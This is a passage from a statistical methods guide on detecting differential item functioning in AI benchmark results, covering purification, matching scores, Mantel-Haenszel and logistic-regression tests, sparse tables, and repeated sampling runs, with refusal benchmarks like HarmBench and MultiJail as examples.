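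Magis and De Boeck also tested the outlier approach they had proposed in *A robust outlier approach to prevent Type I error inflation in DIF* (2012). The usual test compares each item's statistic with a fixed theoretical cutoff, while an outlier method flags only items whose statistics lie far from the rest. In the simulations, the conditions that caused false flags also spread out the statistics of all the items, and the outlier methods were not affected. This approach suits AI evaluations, which often have hundreds of items, but it requires most items to be free of DIF and will miss DIF that affects a large part of the test.

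### Removing flagged items and rematching

Purification tries to repair a total score that items with DIF have distorted. It works in a loop:

1. Compute the matching score from all items and test every item.
2. Remove the flagged items from the matching score.
3. Test every item again with the new score, adding a removed item back while testing that item.
4. Repeat until the set of flagged items stops changing.

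The removed items stay in the evaluation itself. Zheng and Yang stress that a low-DIF set of items neither defines a better construct nor justifies deleting the other items.

Purification removes flagged items from the matching score, so it works only if the test can tell items with DIF from sound ones. A few dozen models are too few for that. Suppose 8 of 40 items are 1.5 logits harder for developer B's models and the other 32 have no DIF. The total score then makes B's models look 0.3 logits weaker than they are, so the 8 items appear to have DIF of 1.2 logits and the 32 sound items appear to favour B by 0.3. With 12 models per developer and pass rates near 50%, the first round would flag an average of 2.5 of the 8 items with DIF and 2.1 of the 32 sound ones. Removing them would reduce the bias in the total only from 0.30 to 0.23 logits, and the shorter score would be less reliable.

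Larger samples don't help if DIF is widespread. Luppescu (1993), in *Real and Artificial DIF Detection Examined*, simulated a test on which half the items were harder for one group by 1.5 logits. When items were compared with the average item, some of the unaffected ones appeared to favour that group. Luppescu recalls that when calculators entered classrooms, simple arithmetic became easier for students who had them, but analysts reported DIF in both directions. In such a case, a purification loop may discard unaffected items and settle on the wrong set. Wallin and Huang note that convergence does not show that the remaining items are free of DIF.

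Advice on purification is mixed even at ordinary sample sizes. Socha, DeMars and colleagues (2015), in *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure*, recommend it with thin matching whenever feasible. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, dispute the common assumption that purification always makes results more accurate. Stewart and colleagues did not attempt it.

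For groups this small, purification is better as a check than as the main analysis. The analyst can choose the matching items in advance by content, as with anchor items, and then run one round of purification to see which items are still flagged. If removing two or three other items makes a flag appear or disappear, the flag is too unstable to report as a finding.

### One total score or several narrower ones

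When a test measures several abilities, two models can have the same total score but differ in the ability that a given item needs. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, 2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning items and found that models with similar accuracy can succeed on different items. Part of the difference came from a tendency to do better on items with a particular correct answer.

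Wallin and Huang show how this produces DIF even when every item works identically in both groups. Let $\boldsymbol\theta$ be the full set of abilities and $S$ the single matching score. The chance of passing for a model with score $s$ in group $g$ is

$$P(\text{pass}\mid S=s,\,g)=\int P(\text{pass}\mid\boldsymbol\theta)\,f(\boldsymbol\theta\mid S=s,\,g)\,d\boldsymbol\theta.$$

The first term inside the integral is the same for both groups. The second is the distribution of ability among models with a given score. If that distribution differs between groups, the pass rate differs too.

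A hypothetical example using HarmBench shows how large the effect could be. Of the 398 usable items, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 298 make other harmful requests. If developer A's models refused 90% of the harmful requests and 40% of the copyright ones, and developer B's refused 80% and 70%, both developers' models would refuse about 308 items in total. Matching on that total would show DIF of 0.8 logits in A's favour on a typical harmful request, and of 1.25 logits in B's favour on a typical copyright item.

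Although the percentages are invented, the mixture of abilities is real. Stewart and colleagues estimated a correlation of only 0.45 between models' tendencies to refuse copyright requests and direct harmful requests. They argue that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorized rather than on whether it recognises a request as harmful.

Stewart and colleagues matched copyright items on a copyright score and cybercrime items on a cybercrime score. Most of the flags disappeared, but they warn that real differences between developers could have disappeared too. If all 67 cybercrime items are 1 logit harder for one developer's models, those models get lower cybercrime scores, and no item shows DIF after matching on that score. DIF that affects only some of the items shrinks as well. If 10 of the 22 items in HarmBench's general-harm category had DIF of 1.5 logits, matching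 on the category score would reduce it by about 0.7 logits and make the other 12 items appear to favour the opposite group by the same amount. Short subscales are also less reliable, which adds the false flags described above.

The analyst should choose the matching score based on the claim they want to check. If a leaderboard presents the total score as a measure of one tendency, they should match on the total, and DIF across a whole category is evidence against that claim. If they want to know whether a particular prompt behaves differently from other cybercrime prompts, they should match on the cybercrime score.

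Neither score is suitable for testing whether a developer's models have a specific weakness on cybercrime. The analyst can instead match models on the items from the other categories and test the cybercrime items together as one set. This keeps the cybercrime items out of the matching score, but the result still depends on how closely the other categories are related to cybercrime.

### When the groups' scores barely overlap

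Before running any test, the analyst should list the matching scores by group and count the models in the range that both groups cover, because poor overlap can hide DIF as well as create it. Pommerich and colleagues compared matching on the total score with matching on true ability, assuming unlimited samples, as that range shrank. The two agreed reasonably well when the group means were 1.5 standard deviations apart, but matching on the total became unreliable at 3. On one 20-item test, an item's odds ratio fell from a true value of 1.45 to 1.00, which hid its DIF. On a harder 20-item test, the ratio fell from 1.39 to 0.88, which reversed the direction of the DIF.

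These results are a best case for AI models, because unlimited samples always contain test takers from both groups at every score. In the biology evaluation, the eight most cautious Claude models had no open-weight counterpart. A regression would still estimate the difference between them and the open-weight models, but the estimate would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve across the gap.

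Schulz recommends building the largest possible samples that match on achievement. With few models, this means keeping only those in the range that both groups share. If eight remain in each group, the smallest detectable difference is at least 2.8 logits. Dropping models also doesn't remove the effect of measurement error. If the group means are 3 logits apart and reliability is 0.88, retained models with equal scores would still differ in ability by about 0.36 logits between the groups.

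Adding older or smaller models from the stronger developer may widen the overlap in ability, as long as both developers then have models of similar age. A paired design avoids the problem, but it can't compare developers.

If none of this works, the right result to report is that the comparison was untestable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, planned to check ten benchmarks by comparing models released before and after each one. Seven had no earlier models available, and the paper reports this as a finding. It also grouped the models by calendar year, which made nine benchmarks testable and flagged six of them, but this comparison cannot show whether a benchmark's own release changed how models performed on it.

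## Running the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic-regression tests

Once the analyst has matched the models and confirmed that the groups overlap in ability, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure and logistic regression can both test an item for DIF directly from its passes and failures. Mantel-Haenszel is noniterative, as Holland and Thayer point out, so an analyst can compute it with a calculator. Logistic regression needs a computer, but it can also test for non-uniform DIF.

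The usual p-values for both procedures come from large-sample theory. With two dozen models, these p-values can be too small by a factor of three or more, and either procedure may fail to give a finite estimate.

### The Mantel-Haenszel calculation

Suppose 12 models from family A and 12 from family B answer an item, and each of three ability bands holds four models from each family. In band $k$, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the numbers of family A's models that pass and fail, $c_k$ and $d_k$ the same numbers for family B, and $n_k$ the total. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

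$$\text{OR}_{MH}=\frac{\sum_k a_kd_k/n_k}{\sum_k b_kc_k/n_k}.$$

A value above 1 means family A's models have higher odds of passing than equally able models from family B. In the example, two of family A's models pass in the lower band, three in the middle band and four in the upper band, compared with one, one and three of family B's.

| Band | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails | $ad/n$ | $bc/n$ | A passes expected by chance | Variance |
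|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.5 | 0.536 |
| Middle | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 2.0 | 0.571 |
| Upper | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 3.5 | 0.250 |
| Sum | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2.375 | 0.375 | 7.0 | 1.357 |

The odds ratio is 2.375/0.375, or 6.33, and its natural logarithm is 1.85 logits. In educational testing this would be an enormous difference.

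The last two columns are for the significance test. Three of the eight models in the lower band pass, and half of the eight belong to family A, so chance alone would give family A an average of 1.5 passes there. In general, the expected number and its variance are

$$E_k=\frac{(a_k+b_k)(a_k+c_k)}{n_k},\qquad V_k=\frac{(a_k+b_k)(c_k+d_k)(a_k+c_k)(b_k+d_k)}{n_k^2(n_k-1)}.$$

The test statistic compares family A's actual passes with the expected ones:

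$$\chi^2_{MH}=\frac{\left(\left|\sum_k (a_k-E_k)\right|-\tfrac12\right)^2}{\sum_k V_k}.$$

The half in the numerator is a continuity correction, used because the number of passes is always a whole number. Family A has nine passes against an expected seven, so the statistic is $1.5^2/1.357$, or 1.66. Comparing this with the large-sample chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.20. Without the correction, the statistic is 2.95 and the p-value is about 0.09. Neither result is significant at the 5% level.

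A confidence interval shows how little the data say about the size of the DIF. Stata's *difmh*, the manual page for that statistics program's Mantel-Haenszel command, gives the variance of the log odds ratio. Write $R_k=a_kd_k/n_k$, $S_k=b_kc_k/n_k$, $P_k=(a_k+d_k)/n_k$ and $Q_k=(b_k+c_k)/n_k$, with $R$ and $S$ for the sums of $R_k$ and $S_k$. Then

$$\text{Var}(\ln \text{OR}_{MH})=\frac{\sum P_kR_k}{2R^2}+\frac{\sum (P_kS_k+Q_kR_k)}{2RS}+\frac{\sum Q_kS_k}{2S^2}.$$

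For the example, the standard error is 1.07 logits, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.77 to 52. In the manual's own example, which has 1,500 students, the first item's odds ratio is only 1.61, but the interval is 1.24 to 2.08 and the p-value is 0.0004.

### Exact p-values from shuffled labels

When the two versions of the chi-square test disagree, an exact test can resolve the disagreement because it does not rely on large-sample theory. If the item has no DIF and the models in a band are equally able, the family labels are unrelated to which models passed. The analyst can therefore shuffle the labels within each band many times and count how often the shuffled result is at least as uneven as the real one.

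Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so three bands can be divided in $70^3$, or 343,000, ways. The models labelled A have nine or more passes in 32,200 of these divisions, and five or fewer, which is equally uneven in the other direction, in another 32,200. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 64,400/343,000, or 0.19, which is close to the corrected chi-square p-value and twice the uncorrected one.

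With larger groups, there are too many divisions to list, but 10,000 random shuffles give nearly the same answer. If the exact p-value is 0.05, the estimate from the shuffles will be within about 0.004 of it 95% of the time.

The three p-values can lead to different decisions. If one more of family A's middle-band models had passed, the uncorrected test would give 0.03, the corrected test 0.08 and the exact test 0.07, so only the uncorrected test would flag the item. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven 7% of the time, so the uncorrected test overstates the evidence. The analyst should choose which test to use before looking at the results.

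Exact tests have the opposite fault of being too strict. In the original example, nine passes for family A give a p-value of 0.19 and ten give 0.024. No value in between is possible, so a test at the 5% level has a true false-alarm rate of 2.4%. With the extra pass, the true rate is 0.5%. The mid-p value is a common compromise that counts only half of the divisions that tie with the observed result. It gives 0.11 for the original item, but its false-alarm rate can exceed 5% on individual items.

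Shuffling does not correct for related models, because four near copies of one model still count as four models. It also does not remove the false DIF that wide bands create.

The case for exact methods dates back to at least 1925, when the statistician Ronald Fisher complained that methods built for infinitely large samples were not accurate enough for simple laboratory data (quoted in Agresti's 1992 survey of exact methods). Mehta and Patel (1997), in *Exact Inference for Categorical Data*, warn that large-sample theory may fail when data are small, sparse, skewed or full of ties, and a response table for 24 models usually has all four of these properties.

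### Significance levels in small samples

Simulations with groups the size of those in human studies favour significance tests over cutoffs on the size of the estimate. In *Utility of the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, Muñiz, Fidalgo and Ferreres (2004) compared the two approaches with groups of 50 and 50, 100 and 50, 200 and 50, and 100 and 100. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel chi-square at a 20% significance level had advantages over cutoffs based on the odds ratio or on a standardized difference in pass rates. *Screening Items for Bias* found Mantel-Haenszel the best of three indices and supported screening even with its smallest samples.

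A 20% significance level makes sense if someone will inspect every flagged item. With 12 models per family and pass rates near 50%, the large-sample formula gives about 45% power to detect DIF of 1.5 logits at the 5% level and about 71% at the 20% level. But on a test of 400 items without DIF, the expected number of false alarms also rises from 20 to 80, so a flag at the 20% level is only a reason to inspect the item.

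An effect-size cutoff has no such fixed error rate. An estimate from two dozen models varies so much that it will often exceed a cutoff designed for thousands of students, even when the item has no DIF.

### Empty cells

None of family A's models fails in the upper band, so one cell of that band's table is zero. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio can still be computed without correcting for the zero, because it sums the numerators and the denominators separately across bands before dividing. The upper band adds 0.5 to the numerator and nothing to the denominator.

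Some programs add a small constant to the cells anyway. According to the manual page *MHZERO= adjustment to zero cells in Mantel cross-tabulation = 0*, the Rasch-analysis program Winsteps adds nothing by default, while the statistics package SAS adds 0.5. Adding 0.5 to the four cells of the upper band would reduce the estimated DIF from 1.85 to 1.53 logits, and adding it to all 12 cells would reduce it to 1.28. With so few models, this setting affects the estimate as much as a changed answer or two, so the analyst should report it.

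Stata leaves out incomplete tables, such as those with models from only one family, and reports a missing value if fewer than two complete tables remain. It uses thin matching by default, which would leave many items without a result in a study of two dozen models, but an analyst can supply another matching variable, such as the band number.

The odds ratio becomes infinite when the denominator is zero in every band. This would happen in the example if all 12 of family A's models passed and family B's results stayed the same. The exact test still gives a p-value, which is 0.005 in this case. The analyst can report this p-value and say that the data do not put an upper limit on the size of the DIF.

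Smoothing is another way to handle sparse tables. In *DIF Detection With Small Samples*, Yu, Moses and colleagues (2008) fit a smooth curve to each group's score distribution before applying Mantel-Haenszel, which fills gaps while preserving the distribution's main features. They consider fewer than 200 test takers a challenge for DIF analysis. Twelve scores from one model family are too few to estimate these features reliably, so smoothing would help little.

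### The logistic-regression test

Let $S$ be a model's matching score, and let $G$ be 1 for family A and 0 for family B. The full logistic-regression equation is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1S+\beta_2G+\beta_3SG.$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ describes how the chance of passing rises with the score. The group coefficient $\beta_2$ and the interaction coefficient $\beta_3$ correspond to $\delta$ and $\gamma$ in the formula for non-uniform DIF.

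The analyst fits the equation three times, first with the score alone, then with the score and the group, and finally with their interaction added. Each fit has a log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted equation gives to the actual responses. If the true value of an added coefficient is zero, twice the gain in log-likelihood roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The analyst compares the first and second fits to test for uniform DIF, and the second and third fits to test for non-uniform DIF. Comparing the first and third fits tests for both at once, with two degrees of freedom and a cutoff of 5.99.

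In the worked example, the score is −1, 0 or 1 for the lower, middle and upper bands. The group coefficient is 1.83 logits, almost the same as the Mantel-Haenszel estimate. The statistic is 3.47 (p = 0.06) for uniform DIF and 0.15 (p = 0.69) for non-uniform DIF.

The regression's p-value of 0.06 is lower than the exact test's 0.19 only because of error in the large-sample approximation. Both tests use the same responses, and if the analyst shuffles the labels within the bands and refits the regression each time, its p-value is also 0.19. Shuffling keeps the number of passes in each band fixed, so in this regression it can change only family A's total number of passes. The regression therefore ranks the 343,000 divisions exactly as the Mantel-Haenszel procedure does.

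Before fitting the interaction, the analyst should subtract the average score from every score. Otherwise $\beta_2$ in the full equation is the gap for a model with a score of zero, which may be far from any real model's score.

The non-uniform test has very little power with few models. In the example, the curve rises by 1.70 logits per band for family A and by 1.14 for family B. The standard error of the difference is 1.45, so the test would reach 80% power only if the slopes differed by about 4 logits per band. A non-significant interaction from 24 models is therefore almost no evidence that the DIF is uniform.

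With larger samples, the main reason to prefer regression is the interaction term. Rogers and Swaminathan (1993), in *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures*, found in simulations that logistic regression was more powerful for non-uniform DIF and equally powerful for uniform DIF. They also found that the regression statistic did not follow its expected distribution on very difficult, highly discriminating items, a weakness that matters for AI evaluations. Few test takers pass such items, and those who do tend to be the most able, so the scores of those who pass and those who fail barely overlap.

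### Perfect separation

Perfect separation occurs when some combination of score and group divides the passes from the failures without error. For example, every model scoring above 30 might pass an item and every model scoring below 30 might fail it. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimated slope grows without limit.

A partial version of the problem is more common with small groups. Ignoring the matching score for simplicity, suppose all 12 of family A's models pass an item and six of family B's 12 do. The group coefficient should make family A's predicted pass rate match the observed 100%, but no finite logit corresponds to 100%. If family A's logit is 3, the log-likelihood of its 12 passes is −0.58. At 5 logits it is −0.08, and at 10 logits it is −0.0005. The log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero as the logit increases and never reaches a maximum.

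This happens often on easy items. If each of 12 models has an 88% chance of passing, all 12 will pass about 22% of the time.

Software usually stops after a fixed number of steps and prints a very large coefficient with a standard error in the thousands. The Wald test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error, then gives a p-value close to 1 for one of the most uneven results possible. The likelihood-ratio test gives 0.001, and Fisher's exact test gives 0.014. An analyst who reads only the Wald p-values would miss the items with the largest differences.

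### Ridge and Firth penalties

Penalties keep the estimate finite by subtracting more from the log-likelihood as a coefficient moves away from zero. A ridge penalty subtracts $\beta_2^2/(2\tau^2)$, where the analyst chooses $\tau$. This is equivalent to assuming in advance that DIF values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$ logits. A smaller $\tau$ pulls the estimate closer to zero.

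Firth's penalty requires no such choice. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix $I(\beta)$, which measures how precisely the data fix the coefficients:

$$\ln L^*(\beta)=\ln L(\beta)+\tfrac12\ln|I(\beta)|.$$

As the predicted pass rates approach 0% or 100%, the determinant approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, so the best estimate is always finite. In a comparison of two groups without a matching score, Firth's method amounts to adding half a pass and half a failure to each group. Family A then has 12.5 passes and 0.5 failures, and family B has 6.5 of each, so the odds ratio is 25.

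| Method | Estimated DIF when 12 of 12 and 6 of 12 pass (logits) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Infinite |
| Firth | 3.2 |
| Ridge, $\tau=2$ | 2.6 |
| Ridge, $\tau=1$ | 1.5 |

Every row uses the same responses, so the differences in estimated DIF come only from the penalty. An analyst who uses ridge should therefore fix $\tau$ before the analysis and report it.

Ordinary estimates from small samples tend to be too far from zero. Firth designed his penalty to remove most of that bias, whereas ridge adds a bias towards zero to reduce random variation. For the three-band example, ridge with $\tau=1$ would cut the estimate from 1.83 logits to about 0.9. That may be a sensible guess if DIF above 2 logits is rare, but it depends on that assumption. The usual p-values also no longer apply after a ridge penalty, so the analyst needs to compute p-values by shuffling.

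Faghih, Bagheri and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Study of the Bias Correction Methods for Differential Item Functioning*, simulated items that 6.9% or 15.6% of people passed, with total samples of 200, 600 and 1,000. The false-alarm rate averaged 6% for ordinary regression and 4% to 5% for Firth's method. Firth's method was also slightly less powerful. With 1,000 people in equal groups, 15 items and a 6.9% pass rate, it detected a difficulty shift of 0.8 logits 72% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary regression.

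A weighted regression did better, at 81%, with fewer false alarms. It corrects for the difference between the pass rates in the sample and the population. This correction is poorly suited to AI evaluations because there is no agreed population of models from which the 24 in a study are a sample.

The choice of method mattered less on real data. Faghih and colleagues compared boys' and girls' answers to a 47-item anxiety and depression questionnaire completed by 387 Serbian adolescents. All three methods gave the same result for 43 items, ten with DIF and 33 without.

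Researchers now also use Firth's method for groups of unequal size. *An Investigation of Differential Item Functioning* used it for this reason when testing an infection-control questionnaire on 676 nurses and 138 physicians.

### Ordinary, penalized and bootstrap tests

The penalties correct the estimate, but the p-value may need a separate correction. In *Detecting Differential Item Functioning Using the Logistic Regression Procedure in Small Samples*, Lee (2017) simulated uniform and non-uniform DIF to compare the ordinary likelihood-ratio test with the Wald test, Firth's penalized version and a bootstrap version. Lee concluded that the ordinary likelihood-ratio test works well even in small samples. According to Faghih and colleagues, it was slightly more powerful than the penalized version in Lee's study, but the difference had no practical importance.

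Small samples in this literature usually have 100 people or more, and the worked example gives reason to doubt that Lee's favourable result holds for two dozen models. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.06, while the exact value is 0.19. With the extra pass in the middle band, the ordinary test gives 0.015 and the exact value is 0.07, so the ordinary test clearly flags an item that the exact test leaves inconclusive.

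The bootstrap is the better choice when the analyst wants to keep each model's own score instead of using bands. It has four steps:

1. Fit the regression with the score alone, which assumes no DIF.
2. Use that fit to generate artificial passes and failures for the same models.
3. Run the DIF test on the artificial responses, and repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of artificial data sets whose test statistic is at least as large as the real one.

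The bootstrap result depends on how well the curve fitted in the first step describes the item. With 24 models, that curve is uncertain, but the bootstrap treats it as correct. Shuffling within bands avoids that assumption but relies on the bands being narrow enough. If the two methods give very different p-values, the item's result is too fragile to report as a finding.

### The Mantel-Haenszel failure on MultiJail

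Zhang and colleagues encountered sparse tables when they ran both procedures on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, to check the anchor items they had chosen with an IRT method. They compared English with one other language at a time. Mantel-Haenszel gave no value for about 32% of the prompt-language combinations because the strata were empty or nearly so. Among the anchors, the share was 37%.

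The reported cause of the failure is large overall differences in difficulty between languages. If most models' refusal totals differ between English and another language, a total that occurs in English may not occur in the other language, and that stratum then contains only English data.

The estimates that could be computed were hard to interpret. The median was about 1.7 logits for the anchors and about 1.3 for the other prompts, so the items chosen for having little DIF seemed to have more of it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the unstable tables. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square showed the opposite pattern, with a median of 15.7 for the anchors and 32.1 for the other prompts. A few lopsided tables can produce a very large odds ratio without providing much evidence, and the chi-square takes that into account.

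Almost every prompt also fell into the class that educational testing uses for large DIF. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the class limits, which assume small effects. Another likely reason is that they classified each prompt by its worst language, which tends to select the noisiest of up to nine estimates.

They therefore made logistic regression their main check and used Mantel-Haenszel only to see whether it ranked the prompts in a similar order. The logistic-regression ranking correlated at 0.36 with the ranking from their IRT method, and the Mantel-Haenszel ranking at 0.24. The regression flagged anchors for non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine languages, and other prompts in an average of 5.6. Its median chi-square was 20.0 for the anchors and 51.8 for the other prompts. Since 20.0 is far above the 5% cutoff, the regression supports the claim that the anchors have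 less DIF than the other prompts, but not that they are free of it.

Logistic regression gave more usable results here partly because it assumes a curve, which lets it compare languages across a gap in the scores. If the totals in the two languages barely overlap, the comparison depends largely on that assumption. The paired method suits this design better than either Mantel-Haenszel or logistic regression because the same configurations answered in both languages.

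### What AI-evaluation software computes

Zhang and colleagues could see the failure because their software returned blanks, but other software can hide it. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026) contains a DIF function for AI response matrices. The function offers only Mantel-Haenszel, divides the models into five bands by total score, and returns an odds ratio, an effect size and a flag for each item. The documentation also lists a chi-square statistic, but the function does not compute one or return a p-value.

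The function flags an item when its effect size exceeds 1.0 on the delta scale used in educational testing, which equals 0.43 logits (one logit is 2.35 delta units). With 12 models in each group, the standard error is at least 0.82 logits, so the function would flag around 60% of items without DIF by chance. The item in the worked example would have an effect size of 4.3, even though its exact p-value is 0.19.

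Several details of the code matter more with few models than with many:

- If the denominator of the odds ratio is zero, the function sets the ratio to 1. An item with no usable bands and an item with an infinite odds ratio both come out as having no DIF.
- If the numerator alone is zero, the function reports an effect size of about 54 and flags the item. Swapping the two group labels can therefore change a result from no DIF to extreme DIF.
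- Missing answers count as failures in the total score, so a model with many missing answers is matched with weaker models.
- A positive effect size means that the item is harder for the group coded 1. The usual convention in educational testing is the reverse.

The direction of an odds ratio is easy to misread in general statistical software too. In Stata's manual, a value above 1 favours the reference group according to the printed formula, but the explanation of the example treats such a value as favouring the other group. Before using any program on real data, the analyst should test it on a made-up item whose DIF has a known direction, and on another that everyone in one group passes.

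### Choosing a test

For two families with one or two dozen models each, Mantel-Haenszel with an exact p-value is the better default. It assumes no particular curve, still works with most empty cells, and produces a table readers can check by hand. It needs at least two usable bands.

Logistic regression is preferable when the scores are too unevenly spread to form usable bands, or when the analyst must adjust for something besides ability. If one family's models are mostly newer, the analyst can add release date as a term in the equation. Each added term uses up some of the little information available, so 24 models usually allow only one. Here, the estimate should come from Firth's method and the p-value from the bootstrap. The logistf package for R, which Faghih and colleagues used, fits the penalized equation.

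The interaction test suits studies of hundreds of models, such as those using large public collections of benchmark results. In a smaller study, the analyst can plot each family's pass rate by band and note any crossing pattern to check when more models are available. Ridge estimates are useful for ranking many items by probable size of DIF, because they keep items with one lopsided table from filling the top of the list.

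## Using repeated samples from the same model

An evaluator with only 24 models can still collect hundreds of responses to each item by running every model repeatedly with different sampling seeds. The extra runs are useful, but counting each one as a separate model makes weak evidence look very strong.

In the worked table of 24 models, the corrected chi-square was 1.66 and the exact p-value was 0.19. If the evaluator runs each model ten times and it gives the same answer every time, every count in the table is multiplied by ten. Family A now has 90 passes against an expected 70, with a variance of 12.03, so the corrected chi-square is $19.5^2/12.03$, or 31.6, and the p-value is about 2 in 100 million. The odds ratio is still 6.33, but its 95% interval narrows from (0.77, 52) to (3.3, 12.3). The 216 extra responses add no evidence about the families because they only repeat the first 24.

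### Three sources of variation

A gap between two developers' refusal rates on the network-intrusion request can have three sources. A model that refuses 70% of the time will grant the request in some runs, so part of the gap may be chance. Models from the same developer also differ, even when their overall ability is the same. The rest of the gap is a difference between the developers.

For a family of $K$ models with $m$ runs each, the variance of the observed pass rate on an item is

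$$\text{Var}=\sigma^2_{\text{family}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{Km}.$$

Running more seeds increases $m$ and shrinks only the last term, while adding models from the same family shrinks the last two. Neither changes the first term. This doesn't matter when testing whether these two families differ, because the difference between them is the DIF itself. But if the groups are closed and open-weight models, each group contains several developers, and only adding more developers will average out the differences between developers.

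Suppose the 12 models in a family pass an item half the time overall, and lasting differences between models account for 80% of the variance. With one run per model, the standard error of the family's pass rate is 14.4 percentage points. Ten runs per model reduce it to 13.1, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 12.9.

Run-to-run variation can be small. When Shao and colleagues gave their questionnaires to each model five times per language, repeated runs of one model differed far less than runs of different models did. The answers were consistent enough to identify which model had produced them. Refusals may vary more. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 18% to 28% of prompts led to different decisions under different temperatures and seeds. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word.)

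Repeated runs of the same models are the right sample when a claim is about those particular models. Shao and colleagues found differences among their nine models on 19 of 20 questionnaire dimensions, and they limit this result to the models tested. They treat their comparison of China-based and international providers as exploratory because the groups are small and mixed. More runs of the same models would not have made the groups larger or less mixed.

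### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which correlation between runs inflates the variance. For $m$ runs per model it is

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same model on the item. Dividing the total number of runs by $D$ gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

If 24 models run ten times each and the correlation is 0.8, the design effect is $1+9\times0.8=8.2$, so the 240 runs give about as much information as 240/8.2, or about 29, independent runs. A correlation of 0.8 is plausible. It arises when half the models pass an item about 95% of the time and the other half about 5%.

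| Runs per model | Effective runs at correlation 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 51 | 36 | 28 |
| 10 | 86 | 44 | 29 |
| 100 | 115 | 48 | 30 |
| No limit | 120 | 48 | 30 |

At a correlation of 0.8, three runs per model give most of the possible gain. An analyst who treats all 240 runs as separate models would underestimate the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{8.2}$, or 2.9. At the 5% level, the test would then flag about 49% of items that have no DIF.

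The analyst can estimate the correlation from the runs. If a model passes an item at rate $p_i$, its run-to-run variance is $p_i(1-p_i)\,m/(m-1)$. Averaging this variance over the models, dividing by $p(1-p)$ for the overall pass rate $p$, and subtracting the result from 1 gives $\rho$. The analyst should estimate $\rho$ within each family and ability band, because otherwise differences in ability and any real DIF will inflate the estimate. A single item gives a noisy estimate, so pooling many items is sensible.

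*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) takes a similar precaution with language models that judged the same answers repeatedly. It calculates the design effect separately for correct and incorrect answers, so that the difference between the two does not count as correlation. Even for the judge whose ratings were least correlated, ten ratings of an answer carried only as much information as 1.81 independent ones. With unlimited ratings, this figure would approach 1.99, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. This value does not apply directly to a DIF study, because the repeated ratings cluster by answer, whereas runs in a DIF study cluster by model.

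### Drawing the runs

Averaging over repeated runs can cancel only the effects that change from run to run. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether a model's errors on different questions are correlated. There was no detectable correlation when the model drew each answer independently, but one appeared when all questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A shared seed therefore makes errors on different items less independent, which weakens tests that average over a set of items. Drawing a fresh seed for every item and run avoids this.

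Some of a model's quirks persist whatever seed is used. Across 24 models, Ali found that the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Sampling that model again with new seeds would reproduce the preference. Rotating the answer options between runs exposes it, because the preference stays with the letter while the correct answer moves.

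### Four valid analyses

The simplest valid analysis is to average the runs into one pass rate per model and item. A model that passes an item in seven of ten runs then adds 0.7 to its family's passes and 0.3 to its family's failures. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio works with these fractions, but the Mantel-Haenszel chi-square does not, because its variance formula holds only when every model either passes or fails.

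The analyst can compute the p-value by shuffling the family labels within bands as before, but giving all ten runs of a model the same label. In the opening example, where the ten runs are identical, this gives the original p-value of 0.19.

If the runs vary, averaging also makes the exact test less conservative. With one run per model, only a few widely spaced p-values are possible. Pass rates take many more values, so the test's false-alarm rate can come closer to 5%. Averaging also improves the matching score, though often only slightly. If a 40-item score has a reliability of 0.88 and 80% of its error variance comes from model quirks that persist across runs, averaging ten runs raises the reliability to about 0.90.

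A mixed model uses the counts directly. If model $i$ passes item $j$ in $k_{ij}$ of $m$ runs, then

$$k_{ij}\sim\text{Binomial}(m,p_{ij}),\qquad \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i-b_j+\delta_jG_i+u_{ij}.$$

Here $G_i$ is 1 for family A and 0 for family B, and $\delta_j$ is the item's DIF. The random effect $u_{ij}$ is model $i$'s persistent deviation on item $j$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. All ten runs share this effect, which is how the statistical model accounts for their correlation.

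The analysis needs a random effect $u_{ij}$ for each pairing of AI model and item, in addition to one for each AI model. The per-model effect captures only general ability, so without $u_{ij}$ the analysis would treat ten runs on one item as ten separate pieces of evidence about that item. As Zhang and colleagues note, the one-parameter IRT model is already a mixed model with random effects for test takers and items, so $u_{ij}$ is the new part. Separating $u_{ij}$ from run-to-run noise requires at least two runs per model. Putting both families on one scale still requires an assumption, such as that a set of anchor items functions the same way in both.

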